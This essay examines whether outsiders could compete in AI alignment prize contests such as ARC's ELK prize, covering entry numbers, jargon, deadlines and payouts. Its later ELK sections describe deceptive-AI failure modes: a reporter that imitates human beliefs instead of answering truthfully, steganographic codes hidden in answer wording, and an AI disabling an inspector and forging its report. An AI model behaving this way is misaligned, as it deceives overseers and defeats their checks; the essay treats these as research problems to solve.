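After the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a commenter who worked on LessWrong, the forum where the contest took place, reviewed the winners and found none who seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment. Each appeared either to work on alignment full time or to have enough financial support to concentrate on it for the prize. The commenter counted 16 awards, but the figures in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* add up to 17. The commenter hadn't entered, because an entry with a chance of winning would have taken about a month.

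Turner replied that he was a counterexample. During the third round, he had been researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he had developed his winning idea, whitelisting, in his spare time. Whitelisting was a way to stop an AI from causing side effects by listing the kinds of change it may make. Turner added that he had no research funding during the school year, so he also worked as a teaching assistant.

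His reply disproves the commenter's claim as stated, but most of the pattern still holds. Turner was also hard to classify at the time. He had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley, and extended it into the final project for a statistics course. So he was trying to join the field while he worked on the entry. Molecule design is not alignment research, but it can involve machine learning, and he didn't say whether his did.

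Turner first won in July 2018, as an outsider by community. When he won again in January 2019, he was an insider, and CHAI (2019) announced the prize as the success of a former intern. Counting only his second prize would leave out his win as an outsider, which is the more interesting case.

Someone in the same discussion proposed surveying the applicants, since one person's experience might not be typical, but no survey seems to have appeared. An organiser promised to write up the lessons of the contest and asked readers to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month. Several did, and one later looked through his posts and couldn't find the write-up.

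### Why winners are a poor guide to entrants

A list of winners mixes together who entered and how well each group did. Suppose a contest has 100 entrants and 14 winners, of whom ten are insiders and four are outsiders. The following two contests, with invented numbers, would both produce that list:

| | Insiders who entered | Insiders' chance of winning | Outsiders who entered | Outsiders' chance of winning |
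|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest A | 20 | 50% | 80 | 5% |
| Contest B | 80 | 12.5% | 20 | 20% |

In contest A, insiders are ten times as likely to win, as a sceptic about outsiders would expect. In contest B, outsiders do better than insiders but win fewer prizes, only because few of them entered. Nobody can distinguish the two contests by the winners' names, but the organisers could have made this possible by adding one question to the entry form.

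The AI Alignment Prize was also easier for insiders to enter. Its third round accepted any work that people had posted publicly since the start of 2018 and hadn't already entered. A professional could submit something they had written for their job, whereas most outsiders would have had to write something new. In the second round, Garrabrant couldn't choose between four recent posts that he thought might qualify, so he asked the judges to pick. One reader objected to that round's first prize going to Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper, because the paper was already under way and so the money hadn't caused the work.

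The reply to this objection seems to have come from Christiano, since its writer mentions that any money saved would be his own. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, whether or not a particular prize had prompted it. He also thought that a rule against work already in progress would push every winner to pretend that the prize had prompted theirs. Rewarding work that a prize didn't prompt is a sensible way to fund a field, but it favoured people who were already in the field and so made the list of winners less informative about everyone else.

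Some insiders did extra work because of the prize. Garrabrant's winning post in the first round had been in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and he thought he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. Kosoy thought she probably wouldn't have finished her winning essay in the third round either, or that it would at least have taken much longer to appear. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but felt that this contest would accept such work.

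The comment threads give a partial view of people who didn't win, because the rules let them enter by posting a link. Some had connections, such as a second-round entrant who submitted a philosophy paper written with Caspar Oesterheld, a first-round winner. Others seem to have been less connected to the field. One asked the judges for feedback, explaining that they only dabbled in the theory of general AI. Another entered a plan for popularising AI safety and added a bonus essay on taxing robots as heavily as human labour. The threads suggest that outsiders entered, but people could also submit by email, so the visible entrants aren't a fair sample.

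### Why entries fell

Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from over 40 in the first round to ten in the last, and some explanations for the drop imply that newcomers left first. One entrant suspected that the winners' polished work had put off about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried to contribute to alignment. That figure is the difference between the number of entries in the first and last rounds, so the entrant was only guessing about who left.

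Another participant came to think entering wasn't worth the bother, because the winners would mostly be fairly established people who would have done the work anyway. A third wondered if newcomers disliked competing with professionals who already had funding. If these accounts are right, the last two rounds mainly drew people already in the field. The organiser who attributed the early turnout to novelty gave a more neutral explanation, since insiders and outsiders could have lost interest at the same rate.

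Publicity was a problem too. During the second round, the organisers acknowledged that entries were arriving more slowly than in the first, and that they hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with a larger prize pool. One reader of the first results hadn't realised that blog posts could count as entries, and might have submitted something if they had.

Falling rewards can't explain the decline in entries, because the average payout per entry rose from at most $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, and the chance of an award rose from about 15% to 40%. One commenter predicted that better odds would eventually bring people back and keep the number of entries from falling to zero. The small drop from 12 participants to ten entries fits that prediction, although the final round stayed open more than twice as long. The organiser thought prestige mattered more than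 money, and feared that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious and so reduce entries further. He also admitted that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

A commenter who wanted the prize to continue made the best case against reading much into the decline. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, early prizes will go to those who are already good at it. Catching up with them could easily take more than a year, and promising newcomers will make the effort only once they believe the money will still be there when they finish. Anyone who expects important new work from unknown people within six months is assuming that progress on alignment is fairly easy and that many people can make it.

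This argument explains a lack of successful newcomers without supposing that they have nothing to offer, but it also partly supports the sceptics. If newcomers need a year or more of preparation before they can compete, they will probably spend much of it learning what alignment researchers already know, and may no longer be outsiders by the end of it.

### How people heard about the prizes

The organisers advertised mainly where alignment researchers and their readers already were. They announced the first AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano posted the first results, in *From Announcement*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The post drew one comment there. ARC announced the ELK prize on its own website and took comments through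 LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work.

Karnofsky recruited for the ELK prize on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was "a bit desperate" to help ARC hire, and he also hoped more effective altruists would get into the habit of examining technical subjects in detail. His appeal could bring in many people without a background in machine learning. But his readers already followed the movement that funded much of alignment research, so the typical recruit would be a member of the effective altruism community from outside machine learning.

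The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize asked readers to repost the notice, and the AI Alignment Awards supplied a short message for readers to copy into Facebook, Slack and Discord groups, which said there were no prerequisites. Messages passed on this way can reach people who have never visited a forum, but they spread through acquaintances, so they are more likely to reach a computer science student whose friend reads LessWrong than a biologist who knows nobody in the field. When the Awards published their winners on LessWrong, one reader commented that they hadn't known about the competition. It had been open for months, so if a LessWrong reader could miss it, most academics elsewhere probably never heard of it.

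People who hear about a contest may still be put off entering it. The machine learning researcher who had criticised the Awards' judges guessed that more than 60% of the people in their lab would react badly to the panel. They might conclude, for example, that the people worried about alignment had money but no knowledge of machine learning. Another researcher thought the combination of large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The organisers answered that they had consulted several people in machine learning before the launch, and that none had found the contest extremely weird. Neither side had measured the effect, but if the critics were even partly right, the Awards lost some experienced people with no ties to the alignment community.

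### Newcomers the prizes did reach

Open calls did get some people to try alignment work for the first time. One reader commented on the first results of the AI Alignment Prize that the prize had prompted them to put real effort into the subject. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that they had taken the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted input from "random amateur LW readers like me". An unsuccessful entrant to the ELK prize reported hitting a lot of dead ends but learning a few basics of modern machine learning. Someone who entered the AI Alignment Awards was glad that it had forced them to read about the problem.

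Some winners went on to careers in the field. Turner became an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Marks and Jermyn, the mathematician and the astrophysicist who won ELK prizes, both later joined Anthropic to study what happens inside AI models. They are the kind of recruits that ARC and the AI Alignment Awards had hoped for. De Font-Reaulx seems to have been at an earlier stage when he won. He wrote in his summary that his ideas needed to be better integrated with the existing alignment literature, which he hoped to do later.

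It is hard to know how much the prizes contributed to these careers. Turner was already applying to CHAI when he wrote his first winning entry, and people who choose to spend weeks on an alignment problem may be likely to enter the field anyway. These researchers' later work also doesn't show that alignment needed mathematics or astrophysics in particular, since they could have succeeded through general ability and learning the field's own methods.

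## Could a newcomer learn the problem in the time allowed?

In the formula above, difficult language in a contest's question lowers u, the share of outsiders who understand the problem, and a short deadline lowers t, the share of those who also have enough time to work on it. Each makes the other worse, because time spent working out what the terms mean leaves less time for ideas.

### How hard was the ELK report to read?

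In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky encouraged people to enter the ELK prize but warned that the report was dense and that nobody had optimised or tested it for clarity. He expected many people to lack the background "to have any idea what's going on", and thought readers would quickly know whether they found it "sort of understandable" or "totally incomprehensible".

This is a little unfair to Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, who described her main job as making it accessible to a broader audience. She did this partly by making sure it answered her own "dumb questions". But Cotra had studied computer science and often talked to Christiano about alignment, so she probably didn't need to ask everything a biologist would.

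One of Karnofsky's questions shows how much a draft could leave out. The authors had treated two claims as equivalent: that the footage would fool a person watching it, and that it would still fool a person who also knew what actions the AI had taken and had as much AI help as possible. The second claim is much stronger, and the authors hadn't noticed that a reader might not infer it from the first. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* describes this as the "curse of knowledge": experts may forget that they once lacked the knowledge in question.

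The contest rules assumed even more background. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed nine features of an imaginary world in which a winning method had to work, and admitted that the list wasn't self-contained. One feature is that the predictor's Bayes net can be arbitrarily large, while single nodes in the person's net "depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's Bayes net". To use this feature, a reader has to know what a node is, and that a "constant fraction" is a share that stays the same as the net grows. If the share is 1%, the direct translator must read 10,000 nodes to locate the diamond when the predictor has a million, and ten million when it has a billion.

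The reader then has to combine this with the next item on the list, that the human simulator needs little computation. Together they rule out an idea many newcomers might try, favouring whichever reporter answers faster, because in a large enough net that is the human simulator. A computer scientist would probably see this quickly, since computer scientists routinely compare how the running times of two methods grow. A historian could follow the argument too, but would first need someone to explain it, and in early 2022 no AI model could do that reliably.

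Familiar words can cause more trouble than strange ones, because readers don't know they need to look them up. ARC's list begins with "ontology mismatch". To a philosopher, ontology is the study of what exists, but here an ontology is the set of basic concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world. In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) measured jargon in 12 million abstracts from nearly 300 subfields, counting both words unusually common in one subfield and common words that a subfield uses in its own sense. "Bias", for instance, is a skewed estimate in statistics, an electrical charge in optoelectronics and a preference in cognitive psychology.

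Lucy and colleagues found that in nearly every field, papers with more jargon in their abstracts had less impact on other fields. This is only a correlation, and papers full of jargon may simply cover topics that interest only specialists. However, *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) cites a survey by Choi and Pak in which interdisciplinary health researchers complained that mismatched terms made it harder to communicate.

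### Did short entries help?

The AI Alignment Awards took the opposite approach to ARC. Entries needed to be only 500 words, according to the website, and the organisers advertised that there were no prerequisites. A newcomer could write an entry of that length in an evening.

Understanding the question took longer. Anyone who proposed a solution to the shutdown problem had to explain how it dealt with the main challenges in a 2015 technical paper containing proofs about agents that maximise expected utility. The organisers also caused some confusion by posting an old version of the rules, which gave a limit of 1,000 words and a deadline of 1 December rather than 1 March. They replaced it after a reader pointed out the contradictions. Under the old rules, a quarter of the marks were for understanding a core problem, so the organisers had at least considered grading entrants on how well they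 had learned it.

One researcher who had worked extensively on corrigibility was glad that the contest would draw people to the subject, but found it "a bit strange" to expect meaningful progress from 500-word essays. Most winners relied on more than 500 words, so the limit made the contest much easier to enter but did little to reduce the work needed to win. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Ruthenis attached a mathematical framework, Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa attached a document with drawings, and de Font-Reaulx attached a research paper with an appendix. The entry from Perez and his co-authors summarised a project in which they had generated 154 datasets.

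The low barrier didn't attract many entrants either. The Awards received 118 entries, compared with 197 proposals for the ELK prize. This suggests that ease of entry isn't enough to attract newcomers, though it doesn't prove that readability is unimportant, because some people sent ARC several proposals and Karnofsky promoted its contest.

Judges can also have trouble with an outsider's vocabulary. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher, submitted an entry that discussed how people value one thing because they believe it leads to another. John Wentworth, who judged the entry, restated this by analogy with Bayes nets and introduced his summary of the main idea as "translated to standard technical language". A less patient judge might have passed over the same idea.

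### How long did people have, and how long did they need?

ARC accepted ELK proposals for about six weeks. It originally planned to stop at the end of January and warned that it might stop sooner, which made it risky to spread the work over several weekends. The AI Alignment Awards opened in November 2022 with a deadline of 1 March, which the organisers later extended to 1 May. Rounds of the AI Alignment Prize lasted from two to five and a half months.

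None of this shows how many hours a potential entrant would need. One reader of Karnofsky's post, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, asked whether he was suggesting hours, days or weeks of work, and several people replied with their own figures. The table lists the reports from the comments.

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Alignment researcher | About 5 hours to learn the report, then 1 hour | A proposal and a counterexample to it |
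| Ajeya Cotra | Co-author of the report | Guessed she would have needed 20 hours if she had started with the finished report | Guessed a 50% chance of winning $5,000 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Philanthropy, almost no formal technical education | 20–30 hours | Proposals worth $15,000 |
| Ben West | Manager with some machine learning experience | A week off work | A proposal that survived some of the report's counterexamples but failed to a similar one |
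| Chris Maloof | Software engineer for 15 years | 8 hours so far, planning about 20 | Not reported |
| "hrosspet" | Machine learning engineer for about 7 years | 2 hours | Two strategies, not submitted when they commented |

Mark Xu of ARC gave the most useful benchmark. He would consider someone with a technical degree but no alignment experience a "pretty good fit" for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours, with ten spent on the report, ten on clearing up confusions and ten on the proposal. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to take less than one. Xu treated these times as signs of promise and stressed that a slower person might still be good at alignment research.

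Thirty hours over six weeks is five hours a week. A programmer or mathematician with free evenings could manage that, so lack of time to learn the problem isn't a good reason to dismiss the ELK results. The deadline is a better excuse for people without technical training. Karnofsky had almost none and still finished in 20–30 hours, but he had discussed AI safety at length with Christiano and others, and his estimate may not include his work on the draft. Nobody in the thread described themselves as a biologist, economist or philosopher new to AI, and people who gave up on the first page were unlikely to report their hours.

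Some people who understood the problem doubted that they did. The engineer who thought of two strategies in two hours found it so easy that they wondered what they had got wrong, and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting the strategies. Cotra and Xu both replied that ARC would like to see them, but the engineer didn't say whether they sent them in. If someone with seven years of machine learning experience lacked confidence, plenty of people from other fields may have kept quiet about ideas that were no worse.

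ARC offered entrants more help than contests usually do. It took questions in the comments and, if it had time, would tell anyone who sent an outline whether the outline qualified, might qualify or was incomprehensible. West, who had never done technical safety research, got most of what he wanted from his week within the first three days, so at least some newcomers could learn the material.

But people can use this kind of help only if they know what to ask. Another commenter, Jeremy, had followed everything in Karnofsky's post and felt for the first time that they might be able to contribute to alignment. Then they read ARC's counterexamples on LessWrong and found so many unfamiliar terms that even asking about them seemed overwhelming. They couldn't tell whether they were unsuited to the contest or just needed to try harder. Jeremy suggested a live Zoom class lasting a couple of hours,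 and someone pointed them to a few chat groups instead.

ARC may not have missed many recruits by losing people like Jeremy. Karnofsky thought a large part of what ARC needed in a hire was the ability to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense, and the report was a good way to find people who did that. It is a worse way to find out what people in other disciplines know, because an evolutionary biologist may have a useful idea about how training shapes goals but no patience for someone else's notation.

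### What would a longer deadline change?

Suppose an entrant can spare eight hours a week for six weeks, or 48 hours. If a newcomer needs 30 of those hours to learn the problem and an insider needs five, the newcomer has 18 hours left to work on an entry and the insider has 43.

| | Hours to learn the problem | Hours left out of 48 | Hours left out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 30 | 18 | 66 |
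| Insider | 5 | 43 | 91 |
| Insider's time ÷ newcomer's time | | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The insider's 25-hour lead matters less as the total time grows. With 48 hours, the insider has 2.4 times as long as the newcomer to work on the problem after learning it, and doubling the total to 96 hours reduces that to 1.4 times. The organisers could achieve the same ratio within 48 hours by writing a clearer report that halved everyone's learning time, leaving the newcomer 33 hours and the insider 45.5. That would be more work for the organisers, but entrants wouldn't each have to find another 48 hours.

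The newcomer Xu described, who spends 20 hours on reading and clearing up confusions, does better. That person has 28 of the 48 hours left for ideas, and the insider's advantage is only 1.5 times. Someone whose children and demanding job leave three hours a week does much worse. They have 18 hours in a six-week contest, which isn't enough to finish the reading. In a 24-week contest, they have 72 hours, with 42 left for ideas.

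All of this assumes that more hours produce better entries, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In the comments on the last results Mowshowitz and Slepnev posted, Turner recalled getting the core idea of whitelisting within an hour of starting to think about a well-known list of AI safety problems. Cotra had the "seed" of an ELK idea in under half an hour, and Shah's took one hour. If good ideas come this quickly, a sceptic can fairly say that 18 hours gave outsiders who understood the problem enough time to show what they could do.

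Turner's full account is less helpful to the sceptic. After that first hour, he worked on whitelisting for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. His second piece, on an objection to whitelisting, took about five hours to solve, three to formalise and five to make presentable. An entrant with Turner's idea and only 18 hours might have submitted a rough sketch of it. That could have been enough for the ELK prize, since ARC accepted outlines and sometimes tidied up an idea itself, as Christiano did with Shah's. But the judges of the AI Alignment Prize were choosing among finished work.

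Longer deadlines don't reliably bring in more people. The fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize lasted longest and drew the fewest entries. One person who missed the deadline had been looking forward to the next round, and suggested holding the prize every two years.

The best test of a long deadline was a $50,000 prize from ALTER, an Israeli organisation that works on alignment. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* appeared in September 2022 and gave entrants until 1 October 2023. One reader praised the long deadline because other contests had often closed by the time they became interested. The prize was for work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research programme that Kosoy had described in her winning essay for the AI Alignment Prize. To win, an entry needed a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural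 properties.

ALTER received one submission and judged it insufficient. A year is little help to someone who needs longer to learn the prerequisites, and the listed topics included "infra-Bayesian physicalism" and "thermodynamic Nash equilibria". Suppose the agenda takes 500 hours to learn. At five hours a week, a newcomer would have studied for only about 270 hours by the deadline. One reader was excited by the announcement but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. ALTER offered to comment on well-written proposals and answer technical questions, but it didn't promise mentoring because it wanted to find researchers who could work with little guidance.

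The result is weak evidence about outsiders in particular, because alignment researchers at other organisations could also have entered and at most one team did. The agenda may have been so specialised that hardly anyone with the right skills wanted to work on it, whatever their background.

### Who could afford to enter?

Entrants worked without knowing whether anyone would pay them. The Alignment Research Center paid $274,000 across 197 proposals, an average of about $1,390 each. The AI Alignment Awards paid about $66,000 across 118 entries, or about $560 each. The AI Alignment Prize paid $60,000 across about 99 entries over four rounds, or roughly $600 each.

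If every entry had taken 30 hours, the ELK prize would have paid an average of $46 an hour and the Awards $19. But ARC gave nothing for 141 of the 197 proposals, and about 90% of entries to the Awards won nothing. Newcomers also had to put in more hours than insiders, and presumably had a lower chance of winning. Cotra estimated that she could expect at least $125 an hour from the ELK prize, based on 20 hours of work and an even chance of winning $5,000. A newcomer who needed 50 hours and had a one in ten chance of the same prize could expect $10 an hour.

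Even winners could earn modest pay for their time. Turner won $2,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize. If his "few months" were three, he spent 78 to 143 hours on the two pieces and earned about $17 to $32 an hour. Ten of the 12 participants in that round won nothing. An organiser later concluded that people usually won't work for "the mere chance of money" unless the sum is enormous.

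The contests favoured people who could work unpaid for a few weeks. Professional alignment researchers could often treat an entry as part of their job, and students could fit one around their courses, as Turner did. West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, took a week off to try the ELK problem. An economics postdoc on a short contract would find this harder, because those weeks would take time from papers that might lead to a permanent post. ALTER reduced this risk by letting entrants publish the same work in academic venues, so a losing entry could still help someone's career.

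The time allowed affects which outsiders a contest tests. The claim that other disciplines have something to add is mostly about experts in those disciplines, who tend to have the best-paid alternatives and the least free time. A contest that mainly attracts students from other fields could fail even if their professors had useful ideas.

Money wasn't the only reward. Karnofsky felt that much of his time on the problem was leisure, and he mainly wanted to understand why it was hard. West wanted to know what it was like to be a junior safety researcher. But these rewards appeal to people who already care about alignment, so someone with no ties to the field has less reason to spend their free time on the problem.

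### Does the jargon mark a real difficulty?

Interest also affects how much jargon readers will tolerate. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, gave 393 people in the United States a text about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. Half read a version with technical terms, and half read one with simpler words. On a seven-point scale of how easy the text felt to read, jargon lowered the score by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods. Readers who found a text harder also resisted its message more and trusted it less. Jargon made no significant difference for the COVID-19 text. People read it in the first weeks of the pandemic, when they had a strong reason to make the effort.

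If the same is true of contests, people who are already worried about AI will struggle through a dense report, while a mildly curious economist will stop reading. The jargon would then especially filter out outsiders by community, including those who could have understood the problem. A glossary might not fix this, since Shulman and Bullock cite earlier experiments in which technical terms put readers off even when the text defined them. However, all these experiments used short passages for the general public and measured how readers felt about a text, rather than whether they could solve a problem after reading it. Academics are also more used to difficult prose.

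The strongest defence of ARC's language is that the problem is technical, and plain words could have made more people think they understood it when they didn't. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either in technical terms or in familiar words. Those who read the easy versions agreed with the claims more, were more confident in their own judgement and felt less need to consult an expert, though the underlying science was just as complicated. A simpler ELK report might have brought in many confident proposals that misunderstood the problem, and ARC's two researchers would have had to read them all.

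Some precision is also hard to keep without notation. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods*, an article on statistical methods that biologists use to compare species, calls dense papers full of equations a big problem for novices, but accepts that in most cases text couldn't simply replace the equations. ARC's phrase "constant fraction" is similarly precise, and replacing it with "a lot" would lose the reason why the direct translator keeps getting slower.

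But a writer can keep the exact phrase and explain it, as with the 1% example above. ARC's readers found some of its explanations much easier than others. Karnofsky got by with a vague idea of what a Bayes net is. He sometimes preferred the appendices, which used simplified code and an analogy with the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Jeremy understood Karnofsky's summary of the problem but not ARC's list of counterexamples. The summary was easier partly because it left out most of the nine features.

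Shah's experience suggests that expertise mattered most for understanding the report and finding flaws in proposals. He had a strong background in computer science, machine learning and alignment, and used a lot of it to understand the report. He didn't feel he was using much of it during the hour in which he came up with his proposal, but he needed it again to find the counterexample. A better explanation would have helped newcomers understand the report, but they would still have found it harder than Shah did to see why their own proposals failed, and so to know which ones were worth developing in the hours they had left.

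## Could another field's kind of answer win?

An outsider who understands the problem and has weeks to spare can still lose by giving a kind of answer the contest doesn't accept. Suppose a contest asks how to reduce hospital infections but pays only for drugs that kill every known strain of bacteria. A doctor with good evidence that handwashing halves the infection rate would win nothing. In the formula for expected successes, a rule like this lowers r, the chance that the judges recognise a good idea, for everyone whose kind of answer it excludes.

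### What ARC paid for

For the ELK prize, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted strategies for training a reporter to answer honestly. A strategy had to work in an imaginary world with all nine features on ARC's list, unless the entrant could argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC promised $5,000 for any strategy that it could break only with a new counterexample. The top prize of $50,000, which nobody won, also required an idea that ARC hadn't considered.

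So a strategy could win a prize without working. ARC described a way for every group of winning ideas to fail, but it paid for them because describing those failures required it to assume something worse about the world than it had before.

The rules also let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pay for other contributions, such as a new counterexample or a clearer account of some part of the problem, but the six groups of winning ideas it published are all training methods. People from other fields could win if they proposed a training method, as the philosopher Derek Shiller did. The idea in Shiller's group of proposals was to train a series of reporters for steadily more powerful predictors, so that each reporter needs only a small change from the one before.

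ARC also narrowed the question in a way that left out much of what philosophers do. According to Christiano and colleagues, a counterexample counts only if the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer while knowing that it is wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a clear case. They contrast this with a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether an object that changes all its parts is still the same object, but ARC set such borderline cases aside. Christiano and colleagues thought a better philosophical account of how a model's concepts correspond to reality might help solve ELK. But to win a prize under the main rule, a philosopher would have had to turn that account into a way of training a reporter.

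### From an honourable mention to a prize

One family of proposals shows how the rule worked. An entrant might suggest rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because when a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator's answer changes and the human simulator's doesn't.

But random answers vary too. Training could produce a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage. ARC had already listed this failure, so it gave the best entries of this type only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

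A more promising idea is to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI do some task. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers the predictor computes while making a forecast. True answers about what is happening in the vault should help with this, while random answers should be hard to use.

But the reporter can pass on information through its phrasing. Suppose it has eight ways of saying that the diamond is on the pedestal. Its choice of wording can carry three bits (2³ = 8), or 300 bits over 100 questions. A plain, honest "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, or 100 bits over the same questions. A reporter could therefore tell people whatever they would believe anyway, hide a code in the wording, and be more useful to the other AI than an honest reporter that uses no code. Hiding a message inside an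 innocent-looking one is called steganography. ARC thought that opportunities for it nearly always exist, so this failure didn't depend on more pessimistic assumptions about the world. Entries that failed in this way also received no more than an honourable mention.

Many entrants saw the problem and restricted the answers, for example by removing differences in wording or asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately whenever a person would be unsure.

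A reporter under these restrictions must give consistent answers, but more than one set of answers is consistent. In ARC's simplest example, the footage doesn't show whether a particular crater on the far side of the moon contains a boulder, so the reporter can answer "yes" or "no" as its code requires, and 300 such questions again carry 300 bits. An entrant could ban questions unrelated to the vault. But if a person suspects that someone tampered with the camera, the footage doesn't settle whether or how they did, so the reporter can use those details for its code instead.

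ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this without an impractical amount of computation. It had to imagine worlds where a reporter could, and it considered this a substantial new assumption. Entries that got this far won prizes of at least $5,000.

The extra money went to people who had foreseen ARC's reply and dealt with it in advance. Cryptographers and theoretical computer scientists do this routinely. Economists who design auctions and contracts do too, since they have to ask how people will exploit each rule. ARC gave entrants similar advice, telling them to expect counterexamples in which "you get what you train for", meaning the model does whatever earns the best score.

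### Where an economist's entry would stop

Some economists study how to pay for honest reports that nobody can check. Suppose two inspectors separately inspect a restaurant kitchen, and each earns $10 if their reports match. If one finds the kitchen dirty, there is an 80% chance that the other did too. An inspector who finds dirt and expects the other to be honest earns, on average, $8 by reporting it and $2 by hiding it.

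An economist might apply this to ELK by training several reporters separately and rewarding them when they agree. ARC considered a similar idea in its results and rejected it. Human simulators also agree with one another, because they all predict what the same person would believe about the same footage. ARC argued that rewarding agreement can help only if some reporters are already direct translators, and may favour the human simulators even then. The economist would recognise the problem, because two inspectors who always write "clean" collect $10 every time without looking at the kitchen.

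The economist might then try showing each reporter a different part of the predictor, so that the reporters have less in common apart from the truth. ARC answered a similar proposal, in which each reporter sees a random selection of the predictor's activations. If imitating a person takes far fewer activations than honest translation, any selection large enough for an honest answer will almost certainly be large enough for an imitation too.

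The entry would probably not win a prize, since ARC could break it without a new counterexample. It would also have to meet a higher standard from the start, because it rewards only the reporter's behaviour.

In this example, ARC would be right to turn the economist down. The scheme has a flaw that economists know about from their own work. An economist could also have won. Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI is a lot like paying an adviser according to how well the client does, and someone who had studied how advisers abuse such contracts might have thought of the hidden codes. But the economist would have had to express the idea as a training method and improve it over several rounds. Other things economists know, such as how often people collude under these payments in experiments, wouldn't have helped.

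### What the rule left out

Under a worst-case rule, a method earns nothing extra for working in most realistic cases. For example, Sam Marks's proposal to penalise sudden jumps in the reporter's answers failed because a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. The proposal could still be useful if real predictors store that picture more smoothly.

When ARC published its results, Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason it couldn't be solved. A commenter replied that this "locks out the most promising directions". Many different models fit the same training data, so the commenter thought a solution must assume something about how the model is built, and a solution that has to work for every model can't do that. Another entrant, reviewing the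 ELK report later, would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment, and wanted to know what ARC would do if it expected AGI in two years and still had no worst-case solution.

The commenter's argument is a little too strong. ARC encouraged entrants to use the model's structure, and entrants could make an assumption about that structure if they could show that the alternatives were impossible. But showing that the alternatives were unlikely wasn't enough, and many disciplines mostly produce knowledge about what is likely.

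Practical evidence had the same difficulty. Some entrants proposed searching the reporter for signs of a human simulator, since a model that predicts people's beliefs must contain a description of how people think. ARC answered that training might produce a scrambled human simulator, which works normally but has internal parts that nobody can reuse for another purpose. A commenter objected that scrambling a program so thoroughly takes enormous computing resources. In a 2017 test, a scrambled version of a simple function with 32 yes-or-no inputs took up 11.6 gigabytes, and a scrambled version of a standard encryption function would take about 272 years to run.

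A judge replied that the extra computation makes no difference in the worst case. Even if scrambling made the human simulator a million times slower, ARC could imagine a world where honest translation is a billion times slower than ordinary human simulation, so the scrambled simulator would still be a thousand times faster than the honest reporter. The commenter accepted that this argument was enough for the contest, but still believed researchers could detect such a reporter in practice.

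Christiano and his colleagues at ARC expected to need experiments eventually, once they had a method that worked in all the simple cases they could imagine. At this stage, they wrote, they used the game between builder and breaker as theoretical fields use proofs and empirical fields use experiments. A biologist or psychologist whose main skill is running experiments had little to offer at that stage except ideas.

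Lawyers and political scientists would have had similar trouble, because the contest assumed that ordinary safeguards had failed. Christiano and colleagues considered the obvious precaution of sending someone to look at the diamond, but worried that the AI might incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They thought extra cameras were sensible but didn't want to rely on them. They also considered not building systems like the vault's AI, but feared that someone would build them anyway if they were very effective. A lawyer could suggest ways to change that person's incentives, such as licences or liability for damage. This might reduce the danger more than some of the winning ideas would, but it wouldn't train an honest reporter.

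ARC had good reason to ask a technical question, since a solution would still be useful if laws and inspections failed. But that choice means the results provide almost no evidence about the value of legal or political ideas.

An entrant could also argue that ARC had asked the wrong question. One who did so, under the pseudonym throwaway8238, had no experience in AI safety but had worked on exploiting unexpected behaviour in complex technical systems. The entry reduced ELK to a model that can detect two facts: whether something that looks like a diamond is present, and whether it is a fake. People can see only the first, so they have to give real and fake diamonds the same training label, and the labels can't train the model to report which is which. The entrant concluded that the problem is unsolvable unless developers can assume something about how the AI works, and suggested deliberately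 corrupting some of the AI's calculations. An honest reporter should then become less certain, so one that doesn't is more likely to be imitating a person or lying.

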